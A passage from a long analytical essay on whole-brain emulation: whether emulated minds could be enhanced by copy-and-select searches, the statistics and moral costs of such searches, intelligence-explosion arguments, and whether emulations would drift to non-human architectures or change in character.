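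A correlation of 0.24 between brain size and IQ means that people whose brains are one standard deviation (roughly 10 percent) larger than average score 0.24 × 15 = 3.6 points higher on average. Some of that difference may come from other causes, such as childhood nutrition, that affect both brain size and test scores. Even if size caused all of it, adding 10 percent more neurons would raise IQ by fewer than four points, and would require about 10 percent more hardware. Doubling the brain would add 36 points if the relationship stayed linear, but no human brain is anywhere near twice the average size. Elephant brains are about three times the size of human brains, so size alone is not enough to produce greater intelligence.

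People with large brains grew up with them, but neurons added to an emulated adult would start without any learned connections. The model's update rules would have to connect them without disturbing the emulation's existing memories and skills. Biology offers few examples of this, because adult human brains add few new neurons, if any.

Engineers might instead add new mental modules, each specialised for one kind of information. Sotala describes Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", a brain area that would let an emulation perceive computer code much as the visual cortex lets people perceive objects. People see a blue cup as blue in both yellow and red light, because the visual system picks out what stays the same. An emulation with a codic cortex would likewise recognise that two programs do the same calculation, even if one used a loop and the other repeatedly called itself.

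Sotala argues that specialised methods usually beat general ones, and that a module for designing other modules would be especially valuable. Better algorithms can bring enormous gains. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became 43 million times faster at one production-planning problem, and a report cited by Sotala attributes a factor of about 1,000 to hardware and about 43,000 to better algorithms. However, the programmers could read the algorithms they were improving, and nobody can yet read the brain's algorithms.

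Nobody has built anything like a codic cortex, so we don't know how much it would help. An emulated programmer could already use ordinary software to compare two programs. A codic cortex would have to do more, perhaps by letting her draw on the comparison as quickly and easily as her own memories.

Some of these changes would make her much less human than others. Imitating a drug's effects would probably leave her within the human range, since many people have taken the real drug. A sense for code would give her experiences that no human has had, even if her motives and feelings stayed the same.

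### Why evolution may have left few easy gains

Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, think anyone who proposes an enhancement, such as a small change to the brain that would make people much cleverer, should be able to explain why people haven't already evolved it. Bostrom and Sandberg had offered this argument as a rule of thumb for human enhancement in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009). Mutations have been altering nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years, so if slightly more of some receptor improved thinking without any drawback, most people would probably have it by now. The weak effects of stimulants are about what one would expect if this is right.

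Bostrom and colleagues accept three kinds of explanation for why evolution has not already given people a desirable trait. Conditions may have changed, so that a trait whose drawbacks once outweighed its benefits is now worth having. Natural selection may have been unable to produce the trait. Or the trait may serve human goals without helping people survive and reproduce, as contraceptives do.

Energy needs and childbirth limited the size of early humans' brains. The brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, or about 60 percent in newborns, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. These limits would not apply to an emulation. Running one would take far more energy than a brain uses, but the owner could pay for extra neurons, while a hunter-gatherer short of food could not have fed a larger brain.

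Attention is another example. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people once needed to keep scanning for predators, while office workers need to concentrate on a text or spreadsheet for hours. They suggest that getting better at handling abstract symbols might be worthwhile even if it left less of the cortex for smell or navigation. An emulation who lived in a virtual office could give up more of these abilities than a biological person.

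Evolution also could not produce some useful traits. No animal could grow a silicon chip, but an engineer could connect an emulated brain directly to a calculator that never makes mistakes. Evolution can also get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse even though a larger one would help. Bostrom and colleagues give the appendix as a possible example. Losing it might have helped our ancestors, but a smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so natural selection could not remove it gradually. An engineer can avoid this problem by making a large change, or several changes at once.

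Even a helpful mutation takes a long time to spread. One that raises fitness by 0.1 percent needs about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years at 25 years per generation, to go from one in 10,000 people to half the population. Some people may therefore carry useful variants that are still rare, and such people would be good candidates for emulation.

The challenge remains hard to answer for other changes, such as reducing the need for sleep. Stimulants let people sleep less, but Bostrom and colleagues warn that sleep does more than save energy and that its other functions are poorly understood. Engineers who removed an emulation's need for sleep might discover months later that she was no longer forming lasting memories.

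The evolutionary argument is therefore weak against additions that no body could grow or feed, but much stronger against fine adjustments to existing parts, which evolution could have made. Unfortunately, these adjustments are also the easiest for engineers to try without understanding the brain.

### Searching without a theory

Shulman and Sotala describe a way to look for improvements by trial and error. An operator makes many copies of an emulation, alters each one differently, and tests them all. She deletes all but the best and repeats the process with copies of that one. Nobody needs to know why an alteration works. Shulman expects that most alterations would leave the copy cognitively impaired or mentally ill.

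A formula from statistics shows how much such a search could achieve. Suppose the alterations change ability by m points on average, with a standard deviation of s, and the test results have a correlation of r with the true effects. If effects and results follow a bell curve, the expected true gain of the top scorer among N copies is

expected gain = m + r × s × E(N)

E(N) is the expected highest value among N random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the top scorer's result is E(N) standard deviations above the mean. Part of that lead is due to luck, so the formula multiplies the lead by r.

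Nobody has measured m, s or r for changes to a brain. For illustration, suppose the average alteration costs 5 IQ points (m = −5), the standard deviation is 2 points (s = 2), and the test is fairly accurate (r = 0.7):

a thousand copies: −5 + 0.7 × 2 × 3.24 ≈ −0.5

a million copies: −5 + 0.7 × 2 × 4.86 ≈ +1.8

With a thousand copies, even the winner would probably be slightly worse than the original. The search breaks even at about 3,300 copies.

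| Copies tested | Winner's apparent gain | Winner's true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +4.3 | −0.5 |
| 1 million | +8.9 | +1.8 |
| 1 billion | +12.4 | +3.5 |

The apparent gains are calculated by assuming that the test measures the true effect plus random error. An operator who believed the first result would overestimate the million-copy gain by a factor of five, so she would need to test the winner again.

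Going from a million copies to a billion adds only 1.7 points. Better ideas about what to change would help far more. If they doubled the spread of effects to 4 points, a thousand copies would be enough for a gain of about 4.1 points.

The bell curve is the weakest part of the calculation. With these numbers, it implies that about 6,200 in a million alterations are improvements. But if the brain is at a local optimum, almost no small change will help, and testing more copies won't either. A search by small random changes can get stuck where evolution did. Larger changes might escape, but most would do more damage.

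Testing a million copies for ten subjective hours each would take 10 million hours. This would cost $80 billion at the 2026 price of $8,000 an hour, or $150 million if the price fell to $15. All the world's AI chips could run 2,000 emulations, which would need about six weeks to finish one round of tests, even at five times human speed.

A gain of 1.8 IQ points is very small for what it requires. One person in a thousand scores at least 46 points above average, so an operator would at first gain far more by choosing a better person to emulate. Alterations would matter once the operator already had copies of the most capable people alive. If later rounds of alteration worked as well as the first, ten rounds would then take an emulation 18 points beyond those people.

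Shulman adds that some improvements might depend on the peculiarities of one brain, while others would work in unrelated emulations. If most worked in only one brain, the operator would have to search for improvements again for each new person emulated.

### What else the search would change

Choosing the copy with the highest score also selects any other trait that goes with high scores. Suppose that alterations which make a copy more indifferent to other people also tend to help her concentrate during the test, so that indifference has a correlation of 0.2 with the score. The winner's expected shift in indifference is

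0.2 × E(N) = 0.2 × 4.86 ≈ 0.97

In the million-copy case, she ends up almost one standard deviation more indifferent than the average altered copy. This standard deviation measures how much the alterations vary in their effect on indifference. It could be small compared with the differences between people, so one round might do little harm. But ten rounds in the same direction would add up to an unintended shift of almost ten of these standard deviations.

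An operator who knew about the problem and could measure indifference accurately could largely prevent it by rejecting every copy in whom indifference had risen more than average. This would reduce the million-copy gain by only about half a point, from 1.8 to 1.3. But she can only screen for traits she has thought of and knows how to measure. Some of the traits that matter most, such as how a person behaves with power over others, might not show up in a ten-hour test.

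### Could improvement feed on itself?

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than humans at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build a better machine, which could build a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Emulations could in principle improve themselves in a similar way. If a few rounds of alterations produced a better neuroscientist, a thousand copies of her could look for the next improvements, and they would understand more of what they were doing.

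According to Chalmers, the crucial assumption is the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more capable than the last, systems become nearly eleven times as capable after 25 generations. But Chalmers also considers diminishing returns, in which a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The total gain then never exceeds about 21 percent.

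The search formula shows how either could happen. Cleverer researchers would propose fewer harmful alterations. If they reduced the average harm from 5 points to 4, the next million-copy round would add 2.8 points instead of 1.8. But earlier rounds would also have used up the easiest improvements. If that reduced the spread of effects from 2 points to 1.5 while the average harm stayed at 5, the next round would add only 0.1. The process would reinforce itself only if the researchers' understanding improved faster than the opportunities ran out, and nobody knows whether it would.

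The search would also have to improve the right abilities. Chalmers shows that the argument works without a single quantity called intelligence, as long as some ability, such as skill at programming, helps to produce more of itself and is linked to the other abilities that people care about. An emulation selected for solving puzzles quickly might be no better at neuroscience, and then the process would stop after one step.

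Chalmers raises a more basic difficulty, which is whether the method that first produces a human-level artificial mind is "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent minds. Ordinary reproduction is not obviously extendible because, as he says, better sex would not make babies geniuses. Brain emulation has the same problem, because making an emulation of a physicist more accurate only makes it more like the physicist, not more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

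Emulation would therefore need help from another method to go beyond the human level. Chalmers mentions altering emulated brains, using them to learn how thinking works, and running emulated researchers fast or in large groups until they create something more intelligent. He expects emulation to help greatly in finding an extendible method. But the emulated researchers might well decide that machine AI was easier to improve than their own brains, in which case the superintelligence they produced would not be descended from any human mind.

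### Opaque brains and slow tests

Sotala points out that a mind can change itself sensibly only if it understands its own design. Programmers could build a machine AI that was easy to understand and let it read its own design documents, but the brain has no such documents. If engineers copied a brain without understanding it, as the 2008 roadmap proposed, the first emulation would know little more about how her mind worked than the person she was copied from did.

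She would still be far easier to study than a living brain. Researchers could record every neuron at every step, and replay the same minute of thought with a single synapse changed. This might turn the blind search into an informed one within a few years. But researchers already have complete access to the connections and activity of large artificial neural networks, and still understand only parts of what those networks do. The brain might take even longer to understand, because it has 170 trillion synapses and many kinds of cell.

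A good IQ test typically has a standard error of about three points, which is larger than the two-point spread of effects in the example. With one sitting, the correlation between measured and true effects would be only about 0.55, and the million-copy gain would fall to 0.4 points. An operator could solve this by restarting each altered copy two or three times, with different questions each time. The copy would not remember the earlier sittings, so practice would not distort the results.

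Testing whether someone had become a better scientist would be much harder. If a fair test took two years of research, or about 4,000 working hours, it would cost $60,000 per copy at $15 an hour and $60 billion for a million copies. At five times human speed, each round would take almost five months. An operator would probably give all the copies a short test and give the long one only to a hundred finalists, which would cost $6 million.

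The short test would decide which copies became finalists, and it might predict research ability poorly. If the correlation between the two were 0.3, the top scorer among a million copies would be about 2.1 points worse at research than the original. A long test of a hundred finalists might still find a copy better than the original, but it would mostly show how many of the apparent improvements were false.

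Some side effects would also be delayed. For example, an alteration might cause seizures only after months of learning. Developers who wanted results quickly would be tempted to skip these checks, but every later copy would inherit a fault missed in one round.

### The failed copies

A blind search produces far more failures than successes. In the million-copy example, more than 99 percent of the altered copies would be less able than the original, and some would be in distress. If 1 percent of the copies spent their ten-hour test in severe distress, they would suffer for a total of 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years, while the search would raise intelligence by less than two IQ points.

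Nobody knows for certain whether emulations could suffer. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, recommends assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original brain, and treating it accordingly. He summed up his worry in a remark quoted in Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*: "We don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses." In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he says that pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse would involve the same cruel impulse as pinching a real one. By the same reasoning, an operator should treat an altered human copy who seems terrified as if she were terrified.

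Consent would help less here than it does with ordinary copying. A volunteer's unaltered copies would probably share her attitude to deletion at first, but an altered copy might not. The change could make the copy afraid of deletion, or too confused to understand what the volunteer had agreed to. People in medical trials can usually withdraw, but a badly damaged copy might be unable to ask to stop.

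Sandberg has also discussed storing emulations indefinitely, according to Gizmodo. A damaged copy kept in storage might be repaired later. At about 3 petabytes each, a million copies would fill 3 billion terabytes. Storing only a description of each alteration would take far less space. Engineers could use the description to rebuild the copy as she was before the test, but she would lose everything she had experienced since then.

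Researchers could reduce the harm by trying alterations first on isolated brain regions or emulated animals, and by stopping a test at the first sign of distress. Tests on an emulated mouse could reveal that an alteration causes seizures, though not whether it would help a physicist.

Smaller alterations might harm the copies less and also produce larger gains. Suppose that halving the size of the alterations reduces the spread of their effects from 2 points to 1, but cuts the average harm from 5 points to 1.25. A million copies would then yield a gain of 2.2 points instead of 1.8, and a thousand copies would yield a gain of 1.0 instead of a loss. Harm might well fall this steeply near a local optimum, but the chance of finding any improvement would also be smallest there. Researchers could measure the average harm with a few hundred brief trials before deciding whether a larger search was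 worth the harm to the copies.

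## Whether emulations would move to new architectures

An emulation with adjusted receptors or a few extra neurons still has the architecture of a human brain, meaning its main parts, the connections between them and the algorithms they run. That architecture suited an animal with slow neurons and a limited food supply, but it makes poor use of a computer. Owners, and perhaps the emulations themselves, would have reasons to keep replacing parts of it until none of the brain's design was left.

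### Five stages

The process starts with a model that simulates every synapse. Its builders need to know only the local rules for how cells and synapses behave. Simulating at this level of detail saves no computation, but if the builders get the rules right, the emulation keeps all the traits of the source person.

The next stage is to simplify the neurons. In the 2026 estimate of an emulation's computing requirements, a five-compartment neuron takes about 345 operations per step, while a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes perhaps 5 to 10. Neurons account for about half of an efficient emulation's arithmetic, so simplifying them would cut the total almost in half. It would hardly reduce the number of chips, because synapses take up most of the memory.

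Engineers would have to know which details of a cell affect its output. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed model of a large cell from the rat cortex. The networks needed five to eight layers, but a single hidden layer was enough when the researchers removed NMDA receptors from the cell model. Those receptors also help trigger the synaptic changes behind learning, so engineers who left them out to save computation might damage the emulation's ability to learn. Hanson warned in 1994 that models that mishandled details such as the hormonal control of emotion would probably go mad or attempt suicide.

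After that, engineers could replace whole regions with equivalents that need less computation. They would need to know what signals a region sends to its neighbours, and how those signals change as the region learns, but not how it works inside. Replacing the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, could speed up the emulation but would free little memory, because it contains about 80 percent of the neurons but, on the figures from Yamazaki's simulation, only about 3 percent of the synapses. The time for updating neurons would fall from about 11 microseconds per step to about 2. If everything else still took 9 microseconds, the emulation's top speed would rise from five times human speed to about nine times.

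People born without a cerebellum can often walk and talk, though clumsily, which suggests that an emulation could survive having its cerebellum replaced with a rough substitute. But in 1998 Jeremy Schmahmann and Janet Sherman described patients with cerebellar damage who had trouble planning and whose emotions had become flat or inappropriate. A substitute that moved a virtual body perfectly might still change the emulation's personality.

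Doctors have already taken a small step towards replacing a brain region. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues tested a memory aid in epilepsy patients who had electrodes in the hippocampus, which helps to form new memories. For each patient, a program learned to predict the output of one part of the hippocampus from its incoming signals, then stimulated the tissue with the predicted pattern. Patients' recall improved by roughly a third. Engineers can therefore learn something about what a region does without a theory of how it does it. But the device assisted an existing hippocampus, the tests covered short periods, and each patient needed a separate model.

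Adding a non-biological module to an emulation requires translating between the module's data and the brain's own code. At first the module saves the emulation time but not hardware. It saves hardware later if she stops using the simulated tissue that used to do the work and someone deletes it. She would lose little by leaving mental arithmetic to a calculator, but a module that weighed evidence or chose between plans would replace habits of thought that her friends knew her by.

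In the final stage, no part of the design corresponds to a part of the brain, so only the human traits that someone deliberately reproduced would survive. To build such a design, engineers would need either a general understanding of thinking or a training method that works without one.

### A thousand minds for the price of one

Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and considered four methods of estimating the answer. One is to find a program that does the same work as a known piece of tissue, such as the retina, and scale up the computing power it needs to the whole brain. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, which might be very hard to create.

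A detailed emulation needs about 10^18 FLOP/s in round numbers, so the same amount of arithmetic could in principle run a thousand leaner minds:

10^18 / 10^15 = 1,000

But memory determines how large a computer an emulation needs, so the hardware a leaner mind would save depends on how much it has to store. Based on the earlier estimates of how much a brain stores and how much a person learns, 20,000 H100 chips could run the following numbers of minds at human speed.

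| What each mind stores | Memory | Chips per mind | Minds on 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed state of every synapse except the weakest | about 2 petabytes | 20,000 | 1 |
| Only the strength of each synapse, at 5 bits | 62 terabytes | about 800 | 25 |
| Only what a person learns in a lifetime | 4 gigabytes | about 8 | 2,500 |

The middle row is generous because it omits the record of which neurons each synapse connects. In the last row, the amount of arithmetic required determines the number of chips. The total exceeds a thousand because a machine built to hold an emulation's synapses has more arithmetic capacity than the emulation needs.

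At $2 an hour per chip, a mind on eight chips would cost $16 an hour, compared with $40,000 for the detailed emulation at the same speed. A lawyer emulated in this leaner form could undercut human lawyers on 2026 hardware. But engineers could not separate what she has learned from the synapses that hold it without much of the understanding that emulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

Carlsmith's figure also concerns task performance. A program that drafts contracts as well as a particular lawyer meets his standard even if it has none of her memories or affections. An employer who wanted only the contracts would have little reason to start from a lawyer's brain. The thousandfold saving in computation therefore gives people more reason to abandon emulation than to streamline it, unless they want a particular person to continue.

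### Copying seconds and copying years

Engineers might use distillation to produce a leaner mind without fully understanding the original. In distillation, which is routine in machine learning, they run a large system, called the teacher, on many inputs, record its outputs, and train a smaller system, called the student, to give the same outputs. DistilBERT, a language model that Victor Sanh and colleagues released in 2019, was 40 percent smaller than its teacher and kept 97 percent of its performance on a set of language tests.

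An emulation would be an unusually informative teacher. Her behaviour conveys about 10 bits a second, by Zheng and Meister's estimate, but a patch of her cortex with a million neurons might supply 10 million bits a second. If the brain divides into regions with fairly simple connections between them, engineers could distil each region separately from its spikes. Otherwise, they may have to work mostly from behaviour and run the emulation for far longer.

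At $8,000 per subjective hour, recording how she responds over five seconds costs about $11, while recording how ten years of life change her costs about $700 million and takes two calendar years at five times human speed. Even if the price fell to $15 an hour, each ten-year example would cost $1.3 million, and a student would need many of them to learn how different lives would have shaped her.

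Small errors also accumulate. Suppose the student responds wrongly in one five-second step out of every 10,000. The chance that it makes no mistakes is

over an hour (720 steps): 0.9999^720 ≈ 93%

over an eight-hour day (5,760 steps): 0.9999^5760 ≈ 56%

over a five-day week (28,800 steps): 0.9999^28800 ≈ 6%

One mistake may lead to others, because it can put the student in a situation that never came up in training. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that, in the worst case, the total error of such an imitator grows with the square of the length of the task. A common remedy is to let the student act and then ask the teacher what she would have done in the same position. If the teacher is an emulation, engineers could load a snapshot of her and give her the student's experiences up to that point. This is practical if the student has worked for an afternoon, but to correct a student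 in its fifth year, the teacher would first have to live through the previous four years.

The student network must also learn as the source person would have learned. An emulation's update rules change particular synapses, most of which have no counterpart in a much smaller network, so engineers can't simply transfer the rules. A student might answer every question as the source person would have on the day of the scan, yet react differently from her to a bereavement or a decade of boredom. To train the student to react as she would, an operator might have to put copies of her through many bereavements, which is a serious moral harm to cause for an imitation that needs less computation.

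Distillation therefore suits the short-lived copies Hanson calls spurs far better than emulated people who run for years. A distilled tax adviser who restarted every hour would have little time to drift, and her employer wouldn't care how she would have aged.

### Replacing oneself piece by piece

In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1992) imagines uploaded people who have to earn their memory and computing time in a market full of AIs. The AIs handle data directly, but an uploaded person needs a simulated body to stay sane, and needs the programs she deals with to look like animals or people and the data to look like books or coins. Moravec's evidence that people need bodies is that they hallucinate after about twelve hours in a sensory deprivation tank.

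These illusions cost money, so she replaces her simulated body, and the parts of her brain that interpret its senses, with a simpler program that supplies only the details she would have noticed. She is still at a disadvantage, so she buys programs from the AIs to replace her inner thought processes one at a time. The resulting mind may think with wonderful clarity, but Moravec says it could no longer count as human in any sense.

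He guessed that a brain would take less than 10^15 bits and that a simulated body and its surroundings would take a thousand times as much, so dropping the body would save 99.9 percent of the storage. Current estimates make the brain the larger of the two. A snapshot of it might take 2.4 × 10^16 bits, while a detailed video game fits into about 10^12. Removing the tissue that interprets the senses would save more than removing the body, since visual areas alone occupy roughly a quarter of the human cortex. But people also use those areas to picture things, and a physicist who gave them up might find it harder to think in diagrams.

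Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, thinks people who want to match the speed and capacity of non-biological systems will probably have to give up their biological core entirely. They might replace the brain part by part, or scan it and then enhance the resulting program. Emulations have no biological core to give up, so this argument gives them a reason to enhance their brains' design but doesn't show that they must abandon that design.

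Chalmers also gives an argument about gradual replacement that might reassure her. Suppose a person's neurons are replaced one at a time by artificial parts with exactly the same inputs and outputs, so that the person's behaviour never changes. If the person ended up without consciousness, it must either have vanished when a single neuron was replaced or have faded while the person went on insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that consciousness would remain throughout.

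The argument applies only to exact duplicates, but the programs in Moravec's story are worth buying because they work differently from the parts they replace. A cheap substitute for the visual cortex might send the right signals to neighbouring brain regions but be organised completely differently inside. Chalmers's principle is that systems with the same causal organisation have the same experiences, so it leaves open what someone with the substitute would see, if anything.

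She might also want to stop before the process reached her deepest traits. In 2008 Jason Riis and colleagues found that people were much less willing to take a pill that would enhance traits they considered fundamental to themselves, such as kindness, than one that would improve their memory or alertness. If emulations felt the same way, they would replace their perception and calculation early but keep their affections and conscience. In Moravec's market, an emulation would have less reason to replace her fondness for her sister than her slow arithmetic, unless that fondness made her lose work.

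Tampering with motives could also be dangerous. The neuroscientist Randal Koene, in *Embracing competitive developments*, argues that emulation would let people try gradual changes even to their reward functions, which determine what they find worth pursuing. But he thinks human intelligence may depend on such a fine balance that most modifications would threaten survival. A mind without fixed drives might become completely passive or kill itself. Koene's warning is speculative, but an emulation would have good reason to change her motives last, if at all. Moravec's forecast is therefore more convincing for senses and skills than for motives.

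### Tangled code

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that people can adjust an emulation in only a limited number of ways. He compares emulation to porting software, making an old program run on a new machine.

Hanson (2016) defended this assumption on a mailing list, in *Critical take on The Age of Em*. He thinks extracting a generic mind from human brains would be very hard, like extracting a general-purpose financial program from dozens of old programs that do similar jobs when you have only their object code, the instructions a machine executes, and not the more readable source code. He also believes in "software rot", the tendency of large programs to become harder to change as they age. Programmers can refactor old code, reorganising it without changing what it does, but he thinks this has limited success. He was still making the case about software in August 2025, on the podcast episode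 *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*.

Rafal Smigrodzki, arguing with Hanson on the mailing list, thought brains would be easier to redesign. He said a brain organises itself from principles that take up far less space than the memories it accumulates. He also pointed to implants that read signals from a few hundred electrodes and move an artificial limb, bypassing the cerebellum and spinal cord. He argued that the brain must have separable parts if such crude equipment can bypass whole structures. Hanson replied that this was a single example, and that nobody knew whether brains were more modular than ordinary software or embodied only a few principles.

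The human genome supports Smigrodzki on one point. It has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, so the inherited instructions for building a brain take up less than a millionth as much space as a snapshot of the finished one. But a 750-megabyte program would still be very large, with plenty of room for tangled code. The implants are weaker evidence because they bypass structures between a decision and a movement, and bypassing the parts that make the decision could be much harder.

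Many banks still rely on code in COBOL, a language from 1959, and build newer software around it because it is hard to replace. Replacing everything at once can go badly. When the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new system in 2018, up to 1.9 million of them lost access to their accounts. Hanson argued in 1994 that the brain evolved in a similar way to the banks' software, with new modules forming around old, complex systems that stayed as they were.

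An emulation's engineers would have some advantages over TSB's. They could test a replacement on a copy and restore the snapshot if it failed. AI systems that read and rewrite code could also make refactoring cheaper, because much of its cost is programmers' time. But nobody can specify what it would mean for a person's sense of humour to work correctly, the way a bank can specify a correct balance.

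An employer often doesn't need that sort of accuracy. A bank that changes systems has to carry over every customer's balance, but a law firm that replaces an emulated lawyer doesn't need to preserve her childhood memories. It can buy a system built from scratch without working out how her brain functions. Hanson's argument is a good reason to expect that nobody would soon redesign emulated lawyers, but it doesn't show that they could compete with AI that isn't based on the brain. They could stay competitive only if machine AI progressed slowly, which Hanson also assumes.

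### How long full emulation would last

*Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, starts from the opposite assumption to Hanson's. It opens by hypothesizing that emulations would be so easy to alter that they would be obsolete almost as soon as they existed, if not before. An engineer could change what an emulation finds pleasant or painful by setting the number of receptors on each cell, in patterns that no brain produces naturally. She could also look for sections to remove, since small strokes don't stop a brain from working. In software, she could connect new tissue to the brain's long-distance wiring, which would be extremely hard for a surgeon.

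The thread's example is an employer called "The Boss", who wants high output, focused work and no interruptions from regulators or protesters. An altered brain would suit The Boss better than a faithful copy. A worker who was not a person would suit The Boss best, because The Boss would owe it nothing. People who uploaded themselves would also make changes, if only to avoid something like dementia. Complete fidelity would remain useful mainly for studying the brain or predicting how a particular person would behave. The thread concludes that if emulations are malleable enough, the economy would run on neuromorphic AI, built from altered or purpose-made pieces of emulated brain, and Hanson's economy of human-like emulations would never exist.

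The account of The Boss's incentives is persuasive, but emulations that are easy to change may not be easy to improve. Most blind alterations would probably do harm, as the search for cleverer emulations showed. The thread answers that cheap experiments would quickly reveal how the brain's structure produces its functions, though its author is less than certain of this. If learning this took thirty years, faithful emulations could be in use for much of that time.

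Neuromorphic AI might also come before emulation. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that a push towards emulation may produce this kind of AI instead. Its developers would not need a complete scan of anyone's brain. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of part of the book, explains that an AI based on only a few insights from the brain could be very unlike a person, and that even a crude emulation might do some human tasks but be alien in other ways.

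In the discussion Katja Grace (2014) led on that summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a continuum between copying a brain in detail and learning useful principles from it. Better understanding of the brain could make emulations cheaper, but it could also supply ideas for other kinds of AI, which might overtake people before an emulation was affordable. He therefore thought emulation as such somewhat unlikely, unless scanning and computers became good enough while neuroscience remained very poor. Grace replied that over much of the continuum, most of the benefit would come from accurate copying, so she would still expect a sudden jump in ability once the copying was good enough.

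Scanning has since advanced faster than understanding of the brain, much as in Christiano's exception, but it has not yet produced a working emulation even of the worm. AI has improved with little help from neuroscience. The designers of convolutional networks, which recognise images, borrowed from studies of the visual cortex, but almost nothing in the transformers behind today's language models is based on the brain. An emulated worker's most likely replacement may therefore be an ordinary AI rather than a neuromorphic descendant.

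Bostrom expects a later transition to machine AI even if emulation comes first. He considers machine AI ultimately more powerful, partly because emulation uses hardware less efficiently, and suggests that emulations might surpass biological humans only in speed and numbers. But the economy could shift to AI without emulated people becoming AIs themselves. An emulated person could ask a machine AI for help, as people do now, without replacing her own judgement with it. She would lose some speed by consulting it in words, and would still have to pay for 20,000 chips. If she had savings or a patron, she could keep her original architecture for as long as the money lasted.

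### Evidence that could settle the question

Engineers will probably emulate a mouse before a person, and a mouse could settle much of the dispute about tangled code. They could replace the emulated mouse's cerebellum with a distilled network and run it for a year alongside several unaltered copies in the same virtual surroundings. The unaltered copies would show how far emulations drift apart by chance. If the altered mouse stayed within that range, replacing a brain region by region would look practical. If its learning or temperament went wrong within weeks, and each attempted repair caused a new fault elsewhere, Hanson's comparison with old software would look right.

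Putting the same substitute into an unrelated mouse would be just as informative. If it worked after a little retraining, brain regions probably connect in a standard way, and a market in replacement parts like Moravec's would be possible. Redesign would remain expensive custom work if every mouse needed its own substitute. Success with the cerebellum would not guarantee success with the frontal cortex, where more of a person's judgement lies.

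If the obsolescence hypothesis is right, altered emulations should outperform faithful ones on the same hardware soon after the first faithful ones run. A gap of a decade despite heavy investment would count strongly against it. If AI developers started adopting circuits from partial brain models before any mammal emulation worked, Bostrom's offshoot would have arrived first.

Once human emulations existed, researchers could study how much of herself a person would give up to save money, which experiments on mice can't show. A volunteer could save a snapshot of herself, try a cheaper memory system for a month, and decide whether to keep it. Her approval would be as hard to interpret as Albob's approval of his own merger. Researchers could also start an unaltered copy from the snapshot, let the copy spend a few days with the altered volunteer, and ask the copy whether she would make the same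 change.

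## What would keep or change a single mind's character

An emulated volunteer who tries out a memory system that needs less computation has to decide which changes to herself she would mind. The same question arises for emulations whose design nobody has altered, because their characters could still change. The copy might have a small fault, or the emulation might live in strange surroundings, live for a very long time, or gain powers that no human has had. Some of the resulting changes would be value drift, meaning changes in what an emulation cares about that she did not choose or would earlier have rejected.

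Human-likeness has at least five layers, and illness, injury or isolation can change one while leaving most of the others alone.

| Layer | What it covers | A human case |
|---|---|---|
| Motives | What a person cares about and pursues | Some people with frontotemporal dementia stop caring about relatives whom they still recognise |
| Emotions | Fear, affection, grief, usual mood | A woman known as S.M., who lost both amygdalae to a rare disease, feels almost no fear of outside threats but has normal intelligence |
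| Reasoning | How a person draws conclusions and solves problems | After a stroke, some people can't do simple sums but keep their temperament and memories |
| Social habits | Trust, manners, ease in company | People who leave long solitary confinement often find company hard to bear |
| Personal memory | What a person remembers of her own life | The musician Clive Wearing lost nearly all such memories to a brain infection in 1985, but still loved his wife and could play the piano |

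Relatives seem to care most about motives when judging whether someone is still the same person. In 2015 Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols surveyed 248 people who had a family member with a neurodegenerative disease. Changes in the patient's moral traits, such as honesty and compassion, were a much better predictor than memory loss of whether the patient seemed like a different person.

An emulation could also remain human but lose the character of the original person. If the emulation of a calm woman became irritable and suspicious, her temperament would still be well within the human range, but her sister might no longer want to talk to her.

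### A slightly faulty copy

An emulation with small errors in her update rules would probably still speak coherently. People can lose large pieces of brain to injury or surgery and still think and speak, whereas small chemical changes can alter how they learn and feel. She might resemble someone who had taken a drug for years, recognisably the same person but changed in mood and in how she learned from experience.

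The best human evidence comes from antidepressants called SSRIs, which increase the amount of serotonin available between neurons. *Personality change during depression treatment* (2009) describes a trial in which 120 depressed adults took the SSRI paroxetine, 60 took a placebo and 60 had cognitive therapy. Patients on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distress, and 3.5 times as much change in extraversion as placebo patients whose depression had improved equally. The ratios are large partly because the placebo patients' personalities barely changed. Their neuroticism fell by only 0.18 standard deviations, while their depression fell by 1.2.

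All of these patients were ill at the start. In *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits*, Knorr, Vinberg and colleagues (2012) gave 80 healthy relatives of depressed people another SSRI or a placebo for four weeks. They found no significant effect on neuroticism, but the trial was too small to rule one out. On one questionnaire, neuroticism fell by 3 points in the drug group and rose by 1 point in the placebo group. That gap is about a fifth of the volunteers' standard deviation, and the trial had a good chance of detecting only a gap of about a third or more. On a second questionnaire, the groups hardly differed.

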